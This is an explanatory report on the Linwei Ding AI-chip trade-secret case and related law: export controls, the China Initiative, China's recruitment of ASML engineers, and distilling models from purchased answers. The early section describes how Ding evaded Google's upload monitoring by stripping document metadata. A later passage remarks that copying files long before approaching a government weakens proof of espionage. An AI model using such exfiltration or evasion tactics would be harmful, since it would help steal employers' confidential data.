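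Ding uploaded the first 129 files to his personal account on 21 May 2022. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, and he continued until 2 May 2023. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, Google's monitoring software missed the uploads because it looked for clues such as a document's author or internal folder, which Ding removed when he pasted the text into a notes application. The software also had to sort through six million uploads and downloads a day.

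Google first became suspicious in December 2023, when Ding, then in China, uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator on a video call that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything confidential, and Google closed the matter. An intern had been swiping Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though he was there. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning from an outside source, on about 29 December, that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. By then he had also downloaded the stolen files from the cloud to his own laptop.

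Press reports give different totals for the theft, mostly because they count different things. Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, totalling about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of them, about 8 per cent, contained trade secrets. The Wire China puts the alleged secrets at 2,425 pages, which matches the Justice Department's "more than two thousand". Some reports mention 500 or 1,000 files because prosecutors used those round figures in the 2024 and 2025 indictments, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

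### From job applications to state partners

Ding began looking for work in China long before he took any files. He started talking to a Chinese recruiter in August 2020, and the recruiter later put him in touch with six companies, with little success. The delivery company Meituan thought he had too little experience with GPUs. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up backed by the payments company Ant Group. Ding made his first upload the same month. In June, Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800.

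That August, Yuan asked whether Ding could tell Rongshu's engineers about Moma, Google's internal website, and whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was once a person had left the job. His answer fairly describes how trade secret law treats general skills, and it suggests he knew he was not free to take the documents.

Ding spent the winter in China, where he and Yuan planned a business that would make large clusters of AI chips work together. In April 2023 they pitched it to three investment firms, including Sequoia's Chinese arm, and all three declined. Ding left Rongshu at the end of the month. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a private start-up programme in Beijing, for his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors say he used a fake email account to invent a reference from a Google vice-president, and sent MiraclePlus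 a video in which he presented Google's technology as his own.

Ding began dealing with state bodies that autumn. In early November 2023 he met with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and reported that it would invest 10 million yuan if the founder of MiraclePlus also took part. The next day he met with officials at a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also signed an agreement with a university institute in Sichuan to apply jointly for public research projects. At the MiraclePlus investor conference on 24 November, Ding listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry think tank among his prospective customers.

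Ding's slides for investors cited an AI plan from China's State Council, the central government's executive body. Around early December he applied to a talent plan run by Shanghai's Xuhui district, one of many Chinese schemes that offer money and other support to people who bring expertise home from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". In an internal memo of 14 December, Zhisuan set out plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

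### Benefiting a government or benefiting China

The Justice Department's *Indictment* shows that prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft and none of economic espionage. In February 2025 they replaced these charges with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets.

Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria refused in June 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, he held that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure. The benefit to the foreign government could be strategic, tactical or reputational as well as financial.

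Chhabria was less persuaded by much of the government's theory of the case. He accepted that a plan to sell services directly to public bodies could show the necessary intent. But prosecutors also relied on Ding's knowledge of China's AI policies and his wish to advance them, and Chhabria wrote that these arguments would work only if they proved an intended or known benefit to the government, "not solely China as a country". Faster data centres would help China in some sense, but so would any successful factory there. If a benefit to the country were enough, nearly every theft for a Chinese company in a favoured industry would be economic espionage.

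### The verdict

At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers disputed the value of the documents and the government's account of his intentions. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files, and some of the information was already in patents. His lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

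Prosecutors had a better answer on the theft counts than on the espionage counts. Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman showed the jury that Ding's uploads kept pace with his business activity, and that he copied more documents when investors wanted more technical detail. The charged period ended on 17 April 2023, the day Yuan introduced Ding to potential investors as Rongshu's chief technology officer. This was strong evidence of a commercial motive, but it did little to show that Ding wanted to help the state, because the investors in those months were private firms.

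Ding told FBI agents that he took the notes "only for my career", but the jury never heard this. Chhabria excluded the interview because agents had questioned Ding after the search without reading him his rights, although he admitted evidence from Ding's devices (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*). The statement might have hurt Ding's defense on the theft counts, but it would hardly have helped prove espionage.

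Bloomberg Government reports that the jury had to mark on its verdict which of the 105 documents it considered stolen trade secrets. After about three hours of deliberation, it convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

### What Ding intended when he copied the files

Criminal law generally requires a defendant to have the guilty intention at the time of the act. Ding's act was copying Google's files, and prosecutors dated every count between June 2022 and 17 April 2023. Those dates mattered because of how the timing of his copying compared with that of his contacts in China.

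| Period | Google's files | Contacts in China |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Ding uploads nearly 600 documents, including 55 alleged secrets | Rongshu, a private start-up, offers him a job |
| August 2022 to 17 April 2023 | He continues uploading until the end of the charged period | He helps Rongshu seek money from private investors |
| Late April to May 2023 | He makes the last of the original uploads on 2 May | He leaves Rongshu and applies to MiraclePlus |
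| September to November 2023 | The stolen files stay in his cloud account | He seeks state-owned partners and customers and cites government policy to investors |
| December 2023 | He uploads 66 more files and downloads the earlier ones to his laptop | He applies to the Shanghai talent plan; Zhisuan plans sales to public bodies |

Ding had therefore uploaded more than half of the alleged secrets by the end of July 2022, over a year before he held talks with Lingang and applied to the talent plan. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer from Ding's dealings in November that he had meant to benefit state bodies the previous spring, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets*.

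On 29 June Chhabria let the theft convictions stand and postponed his decision on espionage. A plan to enrich himself was enough to convict Ding of theft, and Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" during the months of copying, according to the order as quoted by MLex.

Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage on 20 August. A judge may overturn a guilty verdict only if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which a jury had convicted anyway. No evidence at trial indicated that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give secrets to anyone in it. Chhabria concluded only that "by that September-December 2023 period" Ding had come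 to see the government as a source of money.

Ding's clumsiness may also have helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) also argue that a defendant's ineptitude, as well as timing, can weaken the proof. An organised thief working for a state would probably know from the start which files the state wanted, but Ding copied files first, then spent more than a year looking for someone to pay for his expertise.

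### The argument that there was one continuing plan

Prosecutors replied that Ding had a single plan from the beginning. Assistant US Attorney Casey Boome told Chhabria that because Ding later carried out the plan, a jury could infer that he had conceived it as early as May 2022. This argument is reasonable, since people seldom write down their criminal intentions and juries often infer a plan from what a defendant did afterwards. Few judges would have objected to the inference if Ding had copied the files in April and offered them to a ministry in May.

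The longer gap allows another explanation that fits Ding's actions better. He first looked for work at private companies, then tried to raise private money with Yuan, and turned to state-owned partners only after those investors had declined and he had left Rongshu. Boome's opening statement followed roughly the same order. According to The Wire China, he told the jury that nobody may found a company on someone else's technology and then offer to recreate it for a foreign state.

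The government also relied on the download of December 2023, when Ding's interest in public money was well documented. At the May hearing, a prosecutor described the uploads and the download as "two separate instances of the same crime". By June, according to Courthouse News, Priedeman was calling them different means of committing one crime and part of a "continuing course of conduct". Chhabria doubted that someone could steal the same documents again by moving them from a cloud account to a laptop. He also found that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was a theft, a problem Fondo said they could have fixed "with a few sentences".

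Prosecutors might also have avoided this problem in the indictment. Section 1831 covers possessing a stolen secret as well as copying it, and the indictment included possession. Ding still had the files in November and December 2023, so prosecutors could have tried to charge him with possessing them up to then with the intent to benefit a state body. Ding would presumably have argued that Congress aimed this part of the law at people who receive secrets from a thief, and the charge might not have survived. If it had, the jury would have considered his intentions in the relevant months.

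Prosecutors did not bring an export charge, which would not have required proof that Ding meant to benefit a government. They would instead have had to prove that particular files contained controlled technology, that he sent or took them abroad without the necessary licence, and that he did so wilfully. That would not have been easy either, since the main uploads went to an account with Google's own cloud service.

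### Sentence and appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum prison term was ten years for each of the seven theft counts. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution to Google and a $2,500 fine. Business Today gives the fine as $25,000.

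The restitution is tiny compared with the cost of developing Google's technology, but restitution generally covers a victim's actual losses. Google still had its technology, and prosecutors had not shown that any competitor used the files. The judge may have deliberately set the sentence one day short of a year because Ding is a Chinese citizen with a US green card. Immigration law treats a theft offence as an aggravated felony if the sentence is at least a year, and an aggravated felony usually leads to deportation. Ding may still be deportable on other grounds.

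MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported on 19 October that Ding is appealing his conviction. The State Department sanctioned his business network the same day. Federal appeals often take more than a year, so he could finish his sentence before the court rules, unless he stays free during the appeal.

The government can also appeal the acquittal. Double jeopardy would not prevent this, because the jury had already convicted Ding and an appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial. The Justice Department had 30 days to appeal, and The Next Web noted in August that it had not said whether it would. It would have to persuade the court that a rational jury could have inferred Ding's intention from later events, which is easier than proving that the inference was correct.

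### Cases in which prosecutors proved a link

Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer whom Belgian police arrested in 2018, worked for China's Ministry of State Security. Using a false name, he invited foreign aviation engineers to lecture in China and then asked them for more sensitive information. In 2017 an engineer from the American jet engine maker GE Aviation accepted an invitation to speak in Nanjing. The FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. Xu asked for technical details of GE's composite engine parts and a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop, then travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer.

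Prosecutors could prove the state link through Xu's job as an intelligence officer, and his messages tied his intent directly to the act by showing what he wanted before he received it. A jury convicted him in 2021 of attempted economic espionage, conspiracy and related theft offences. A case this clear is rare because intelligence officers do not usually travel to countries that will arrest them at the request of the United States.

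Walter Liew was a private businessman in California whose secrets for making white pigment ended up with Pangang. State-owned Chinese companies paid his firm more than $20 million under contracts, and he knew that China's government had made the technology a priority. The policy evidence meant more in his case than in Ding's because a state-owned customer was waiting for the technology. Liew received 15 years in prison in 2014 for economic espionage and other crimes.

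Xiaoqing Zheng's case is the closest to Ding's. Zheng was an engineer who worked on turbine seals at GE's power business in New York State. He also had business interests in two Chinese companies that developed turbine parts. In 2018 he hid stolen files in the code of a sunset photograph and emailed the photograph to himself. Like Ding, he had no post in the Chinese government and stood to profit from the theft.

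Zheng, however, already had ties to the state. Prosecutors alleged that his companies received financial and other support from the Chinese government and had worked with officials to arrange research agreements with state institutions. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and he was sentenced to two years in prison. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the conviction in August 2024.

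The conspiracy charge against Zheng suited this kind of evidence because a conspiracy lasts as long as the agreement does. Prosecutors could use what Zheng and his partners did throughout to show what they had agreed to achieve. Ding was not charged with conspiracy. Yuan's question about Moma suggests an interest in Google's knowledge, but it is not nearly enough to show an agreement to steal files for the state.

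| | State link | When it existed | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | He was an intelligence officer | Throughout the operation | 20 years |
| Liew | State-owned companies paid him for the technology | During the scheme | 15 years |
| Zheng | His companies had public support and research agreements with state institutions | During the scheme, according to prosecutors | 2 years |
| Ding | He sought state partners, customers and talent-plan support | Months after the charged copying | 364 days, for theft only |

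The Next Web writes that prosecutors usually prove an intent to benefit a government through communications, payments or a documented relationship. Each is much stronger evidence if it dates from before or during the theft. A contract with a state-owned buyer shows who was expecting the technology, and a request from an official shows what the official wanted. An application to a talent plan is weaker evidence because it shows only what the applicant hoped to receive, but it could matter a great deal if the applicant promised a particular technology and then copied the files for it. National policy documents are weak evidence on their own, because everyone in the Chinese AI industry can read them.

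These cases also suggest how a careful thief might avoid an espionage conviction. If someone copies the files first and approaches the government a year later, prosecutors have the same problem as in Ding's case of proving that the thief meant to benefit the government when copying them. They can still charge theft, but it carries a lower maximum sentence, and the state may benefit just as much.

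### Whether prosecutors would have charged this over another country

At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But two months later he let the espionage charges go to trial. Law360 also reports that in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

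The remark is hard to accept for the theft charges. In 2019 the same US attorney's office charged Anthony Levandowski, although no foreign state was involved. Levandowski was an engineer who had taken files from Google's self-driving car project before starting his own company, which Uber then bought. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months, about six months more than Ding, although President Trump later pardoned him. Ding copied more than a thousand confidential documents while secretly running a competing start-up, and he would probably have faced theft charges wherever the start-up was.

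Chhabria's suspicion is more plausible for the espionage charges. Prosecutors have brought section 1831 charges involving friendly countries, but the known cases had a much more direct link to a foreign government. In 2001 they charged two scientists over genetic research material allegedly taken for a research institute funded by the Japanese government. In 2011 Elliot Doxer, an employee of the internet company Akamai, pleaded guilty after offering confidential information to the Israeli consulate in Boston and then passing it to an FBI agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer. Prosecutors seem very unlikely to add seven espionage counts because a founder had applied for a French innovation grant and listed a state-owned French company as a possible customer.

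Prosecutors can reasonably pay more attention to China. The US government regards it as the main state behind the theft of American technology, and China's talent plans reward people for bringing home knowledge they gained abroad. That may justify investigating a case like Ding's more thoroughly, but prosecutors still have to prove as much as they would in any other case. They also had more reason than usual to be careful, because they had lost several cases against academics under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ended in 2022.

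## Know-how carried by employees and recruits

American law restricts the experience an engineer takes to a new job far less than it restricts files. Such know-how is also hard to quantify. Prosecutors could count the documents Linwei Ding uploaded, but they have no similar measure when an engineer leaves with only experience.

### Skill that no file contains

In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design was in print, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

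Chipmaking depends even more on such contact. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes machines that must hold tolerances often smaller than an atom across thousands of interdependent processes. A slight error in temperature, vibration or alignment can ruin the chips, and finding the cause of the error takes practice.

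In its *Deemed Export FAQs*, written before 2013 and still posted, BIS says that "there is no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

### When showing a design to a colleague is an export

An employer in the United States makes a deemed export when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. The definition in BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) does not cover compiled software, which people can run but not easily read. A conversation or a look at a screen can be a release if it reveals the technology.

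The employer first checks whether the information is on the control list. Published information and fundamental research are exempt, as they are for ordinary exports. The list has no entry for methods of training AI models, so an AI laboratory can normally share its methods with a Chinese employee on a work visa without a licence.

If the technology is controlled, the employer checks the colleague's citizenship or immigration status. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), or refugees and people with asylum who qualify as protected persons. It applies to everyone else, including students, tourists and engineers on work visas. If the rule applies, the employer asks whether it would need a licence to send the same technology to the colleague's country, and whether an exception covers the release.

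BIS takes that country to be the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A Chinese citizen who later became Canadian counts as Canadian, according to an archived BIS answer. The latest status is a rough guide to a person's current ties, and an employer can check it from a document. In unclear cases, BIS looks at the person's family, work and finances. The separate American rules for military technology are stricter because they count every country whose citizenship a person holds or has held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains.

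A company may hire an engineer who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, and it applies the usual test to any technology it shows them. But if the engineer is only on leave from that organisation, BIS treats a release of technology to the engineer as a release to the organisation, which can require a licence even if the technology is not on the control list.

### One engineer, two kinds of status

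Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a team in California that designs AI processors of the H100's class. Under the AI-chip rule, her employer would need a licence to send the layout to Shanghai but not to show it to her. BIS excluded deemed exports, such as showing her the layout, when it wrote the rule in October 2022, and the exclusion was still in the June 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*. Her employer would still have to check the older entries on the control list, one of which (3E002) covers technology for certain fast processor cores.

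Six months later the team moves to a new manufacturing process, and her manager wants her to work with the foundry on recipes for gate-all-around transistors. For this technology, BIS has kept the licence requirement for citizens of China and other countries in groups D:1 and D:5, so the company needs a licence before she sees a recipe. Colleagues of the same nationality who were already employed on 6 September 2024 can continue under a general licence with reporting requirements, as Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, explains to its staff. If one of them leaves, the employer must tell BIS within 30 days. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2024), asked whether that duty continues once such an employee becomes a permanent resident.

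When a Chinese engineer gets a green card, the deemed export rule stops applying to her, even though her knowledge, relatives and Chinese passport haven't changed. But the card also makes her a "US person" wherever she goes, so a different rule applies if she takes a job in China.

| What the engineer does | On a work visa | With a green card |
|---|---|---|
| Sees an AI chip's layout in California | No licence under the AI-chip rule; an older entry may apply | No licence |
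| Sees a gate-all-around recipe in California | Licence needed | No licence |
| Emails either one to Shanghai | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Moves to China and services machines at an advanced chip factory owned by a Chinese company | No longer a US person after leaving | Licence needed |

According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, the agency processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in calendar year 2025, with an average wait of 62 days. The report's account of licensing gives no separate figure for deemed exports, so the overall average shows only how long a new employee might have to wait.

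### What a licence does after the engineer has seen the recipe

A deemed export licence lets an employer show technology to a foreign employee, but it does very little to stop the employee from stealing it later. BIS can require a plan for controlling access through physical and computer security, staff screening and training, which may help. An employee who takes the technology to Shanghai commits the same export offence whether or not the employer had a licence to show it to her. Employers don't need a deemed export licence for green-card holders such as Ding.

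In its *Management Alert* (2023), the Department of Commerce OIG objected to the exclusion for AI chips. Licensing lets BIS examine a Chinese national before a company shares controlled technology with that person, and the exclusion removed that opportunity. BIS and the other agencies replied that American companies' technological lead could suffer without foreign engineers. They judged that the security benefit of this talent outweighed the risk of unlawful transfers.

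The Department of Commerce OIG's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) revisited the subject. Its auditors accepted the policy but found that BIS relied on companies' internal controls and had no programme to assess whether they worked. BIS at first declined to draw up a plan to reduce the risk, but in August 2024 it agreed to act and promised more outreach to companies. Outreach can explain the rules, but it is a poor substitute for checking who opened a company's files.

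Even when BIS issues licences, its monitoring has been weak. In 2002, Congress's audit office recommended that Commerce check whether employers were meeting the security conditions in their deemed export licences. In 2011, it found that the department still had no programme to do so. A senior BIS official later told the inspector general that the department had carried out the 2002 recommendations.

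### Americans who help Chinese chip factories

The October 2022 BIS rule also required "US persons" to get a licence for certain activities that support the development or production of advanced chips in China. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents and protected persons anywhere, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States.

The restriction applies even when the goods involved are not subject to the EAR. An American engineer may need a licence to service a Japanese machine in a Wuhan factory if the factory makes memory chips past set thresholds, or logic chips that use non-planar transistors or a process node of 16/14 nanometres or below. BIS later said its main concerns were delivering items, authorising deliveries and servicing equipment, and that it did not mean to cover clerical work. It is less clear whether the restriction covers an engineer who only gives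 advice.

Within days, before the explanation came, American toolmakers pulled staff out of the memory maker YMTC, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They had to quit their jobs, give up their citizenship or risk prosecution. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen for years, but company filings in 2025 listed him as Chinese.

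In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in many allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. ASML could then use American staff in China again wherever Dutch law allowed the work. The rule still applies to Americans employed by Chinese chipmakers. It probably had its greatest effect in its first month, when it removed experienced people from factories that could not quickly replace them. It does not cover Dutch or Taiwanese engineers, or Americans who give up their citizenship.

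### What an employee may take to the next job

Trade secret law protects an employer's particular secrets but lets employees take their general skills to a new job. An engineer may use what any good engineer would have learned in the same post, such as how to diagnose a failing production step. The exact gas mixture that solved the problem at the old factory may be a trade secret, and most courts would treat it the same whether the engineer memorised or copied it. General skills and secrets are hard to separate in practice, because someone who knows which experiment failed will avoid repeating it without deciding to use a secret.

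Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court also may not forbid someone to take a job. It may attach conditions, but only on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". Some states' laws have allowed courts to go further. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying Illinois law kept a PepsiCo manager out of a new post at Quaker for several months, on the theory that he would inevitably rely on PepsiCo's plans. California's courts reject that theory.

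California also voids noncompete agreements, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since January 2024 it has applied the ban even to contracts signed in other states. A chip designer in Santa Clara can therefore leave for a rival, including a Chinese company's California office, and start work immediately. The employer can still enforce a confidentiality agreement and sue over stolen files.

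There is a serious argument for letting engineers change employers freely. The law professor Ronald Gilson proposed in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley outgrow the technology district around Boston, because engineers spread good ideas when they changed jobs. A ban on moving to foreign competitors could be narrower than an ordinary non-compete clause, but someone would have to decide which employers count as foreign and how long an engineer must go without work.

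### The lithography prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine with the help of former ASML engineers. ASML is the only company that sells such machines, and told Reuters it has never sold one to a customer in China. The prototype, finished in early 2025, fills nearly an entire factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

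The account relies largely on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, though Reuters confirmed some details with others and in government documents. Recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, who had the knowledge and fewer professional ties holding them back. One received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Government policy documents set bonuses for chip experts from abroad starting at 3 to 5 million yuan (at least $420,000). The two people said reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the veterans.

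About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera films each desk. The project seems to be deliberately passing on the kind of skill that Collins's laser builders picked up by visiting one another, and recording it so that it remains after the veterans leave.

As far as anyone has shown, export controls kept complete EUV machines out of China, but they did not keep out the parts. The project salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to two people. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

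The rules on people were even less useful. BIS has a version of the deemed export rule that covers releases of technology in other countries, but ASML's engineers had learned their trade as trusted employees. The US-persons rule would cover only recruits who were American citizens or green card holders. The engineers had signed confidentiality agreements, but ASML has found these hard to enforce across borders, and European privacy law limits how far the company can track former staff. ASML said it cannot control where former staff work. To sue, it would have to identify a specific secret in a machine it cannot inspect.

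Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that one prominent China watcher called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. That criticism is fair if engineers took documents, but if they retired, moved and used their experience, it is hard to name a law that the Dutch failed to enforce.

The recruits' value depends on how soon the machine makes chips. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV 18 years later, in 2019. At that pace, China would reach the same point in 2043. The government's target is 2028, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. China will surely need less than 18 years, because it knows that the method works and has people who have seen it work. But the prototype still lacks mirrors as precise as those made by Zeiss, ASML's German supplier,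 and Gilli and colleagues point out that acquiring a machine or its parts does not provide relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the whole system.

Later reporting supports the slower estimates. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that the prototype had still produced no chips in August 2026. Even in the older deep ultraviolet technology, China was making about five machines a year, against ASML's 130. More recently, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed an EUV light source and promised a commercial product in three to five years. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

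In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that a complete EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied it, noting that its machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that no one has published evidence for the claim. If China did have a machine, the recruits would matter more, because they are the people there best able to keep it running.

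### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prioritise trade secret theft and other economic espionage linked to China. Its clear successes included the jury convictions of Yanjun Xu, an intelligence officer, and Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for drink-can coatings while seeking support from a Chinese talent programme. Prosecutors also pursued the turbine engineer Xiaoqing Zheng during these years, but a jury didn't convict him until March 2022, a few weeks after the Initiative ended.

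Many other cases involved no stolen secret. Prosecutors charged academics with concealing from universities and grant agencies that they had Chinese posts or funding. The Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury could not agree on a verdict. A jury convicted Feng Tao of the University of Kansas in 2022, but the judge threw out most of the verdict and an appeals court reversed the rest in 2024.

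Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* assembled 77 cases with about 150 defendants in December 2021. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, and nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage. The conviction rate was low partly because courts could not reach suspects in China, but that does not explain why a programme named for economic espionage spent so much effort on disclosure forms.

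### Scientists who leave

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). About 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those who had won federal grants now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars distributed the survey, so worried scientists were probably more likely to answer.

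Records of where scientists work are better evidence than their stated fears. A 2024 Stanford University brief on the same research reported that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose 75 per cent after the Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. The pandemic, visa limits and rising Chinese salaries also encouraged people to leave or stay away, and neither result isolates the effect of the prosecutions.

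Researchers who leave in this way take their know-how to China lawfully. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist and one of the few prominent defendants without Chinese heritage, was convicted of lying about his ties to a university in Wuhan and took up a post in Shenzhen in 2025. The United States could also lose a lot of AI know-how this way, because researchers who took their first degree in China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, according to the think tank MacroPolo.

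### Export controls as a reason not to hire

BIS does not regulate hiring, but a company that rejects every applicant with a Chinese name for fear of the deemed export rule is breaking federal discrimination law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, none of whom can trigger the deemed export rule. Federal law also bans discrimination by national origin, which protects engineers on work visas too.

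General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle findings that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents during export compliance checks. That year, the Justice Department told employers to keep export checks separate from the process of verifying that each new employee is allowed to work. It also sued SpaceX, alleging that the rocket company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, but dropped the case in 2025.

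An employer may still ask about nationality when a job involves controlled technology, and may need to apply for a licence. Hiring someone else without giving a reason is easier. A rejected applicant would have trouble proving that nationality was the cause, so the law is probably more effective against written policies than against employers who avoid these applicants without saying so.

### The security officials' reply

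Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department official who ended the China Initiative in February 2022, concluded that genuine security concerns, not bias, had driven prosecutors' cases. But he also found that the programme's name and some of its charges had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. The department would continue to prosecute theft on Beijing's behalf under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

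Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said a few weeks earlier that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology and opened a new one about every 12 hours. Investigations can begin with only a suspicion, so these figures are weak evidence of how much theft occurs. The officials' point about recruitment has better support. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of technology companies, and the Shenzhen project, if Reuters' sources are right, shows what well-chosen recruits can contribute.

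That is a good argument for watching who approaches engineers with rare skills and for paying those engineers enough to stay. It gives much less support to prosecuting professors over grant forms, since no such prosecution would have kept a retired lithography engineer from accepting a job in Shenzhen.

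## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, gives a developer some of an American model's abilities without access to its engineers or weights. Export controls and trade secret law are both poorly suited to distillation because the American model's owner sells those answers.

### What distillation transfers

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every candidate for the next token a probability and then picks one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the textbook form of distillation in 2015. A "student" model learns from the full set of probabilities that a "teacher" model produces, and training reduces this quantity:

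loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all candidate tokens. The loss is smallest when the two models agree. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives "Canberra" 97 per cent and "Sydney" 2 per cent. A student trained on both numbers learns the answer and that Sydney is the most likely mistake. A paying customer usually sees only the text, so a student trained on purchased answers learns only "Canberra" and needs many more examples.

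The student keeps its own weights, and often has far fewer of them than the teacher. It learns to behave like the teacher on the kinds of questions in its training data, so answers about programming will not teach it much medicine. It may also fail to pick up the teacher's refusals. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered some of a teacher's actual weights through a public interface, but only the last layer of two small OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder.

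AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical small project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and published the work in November 2024.

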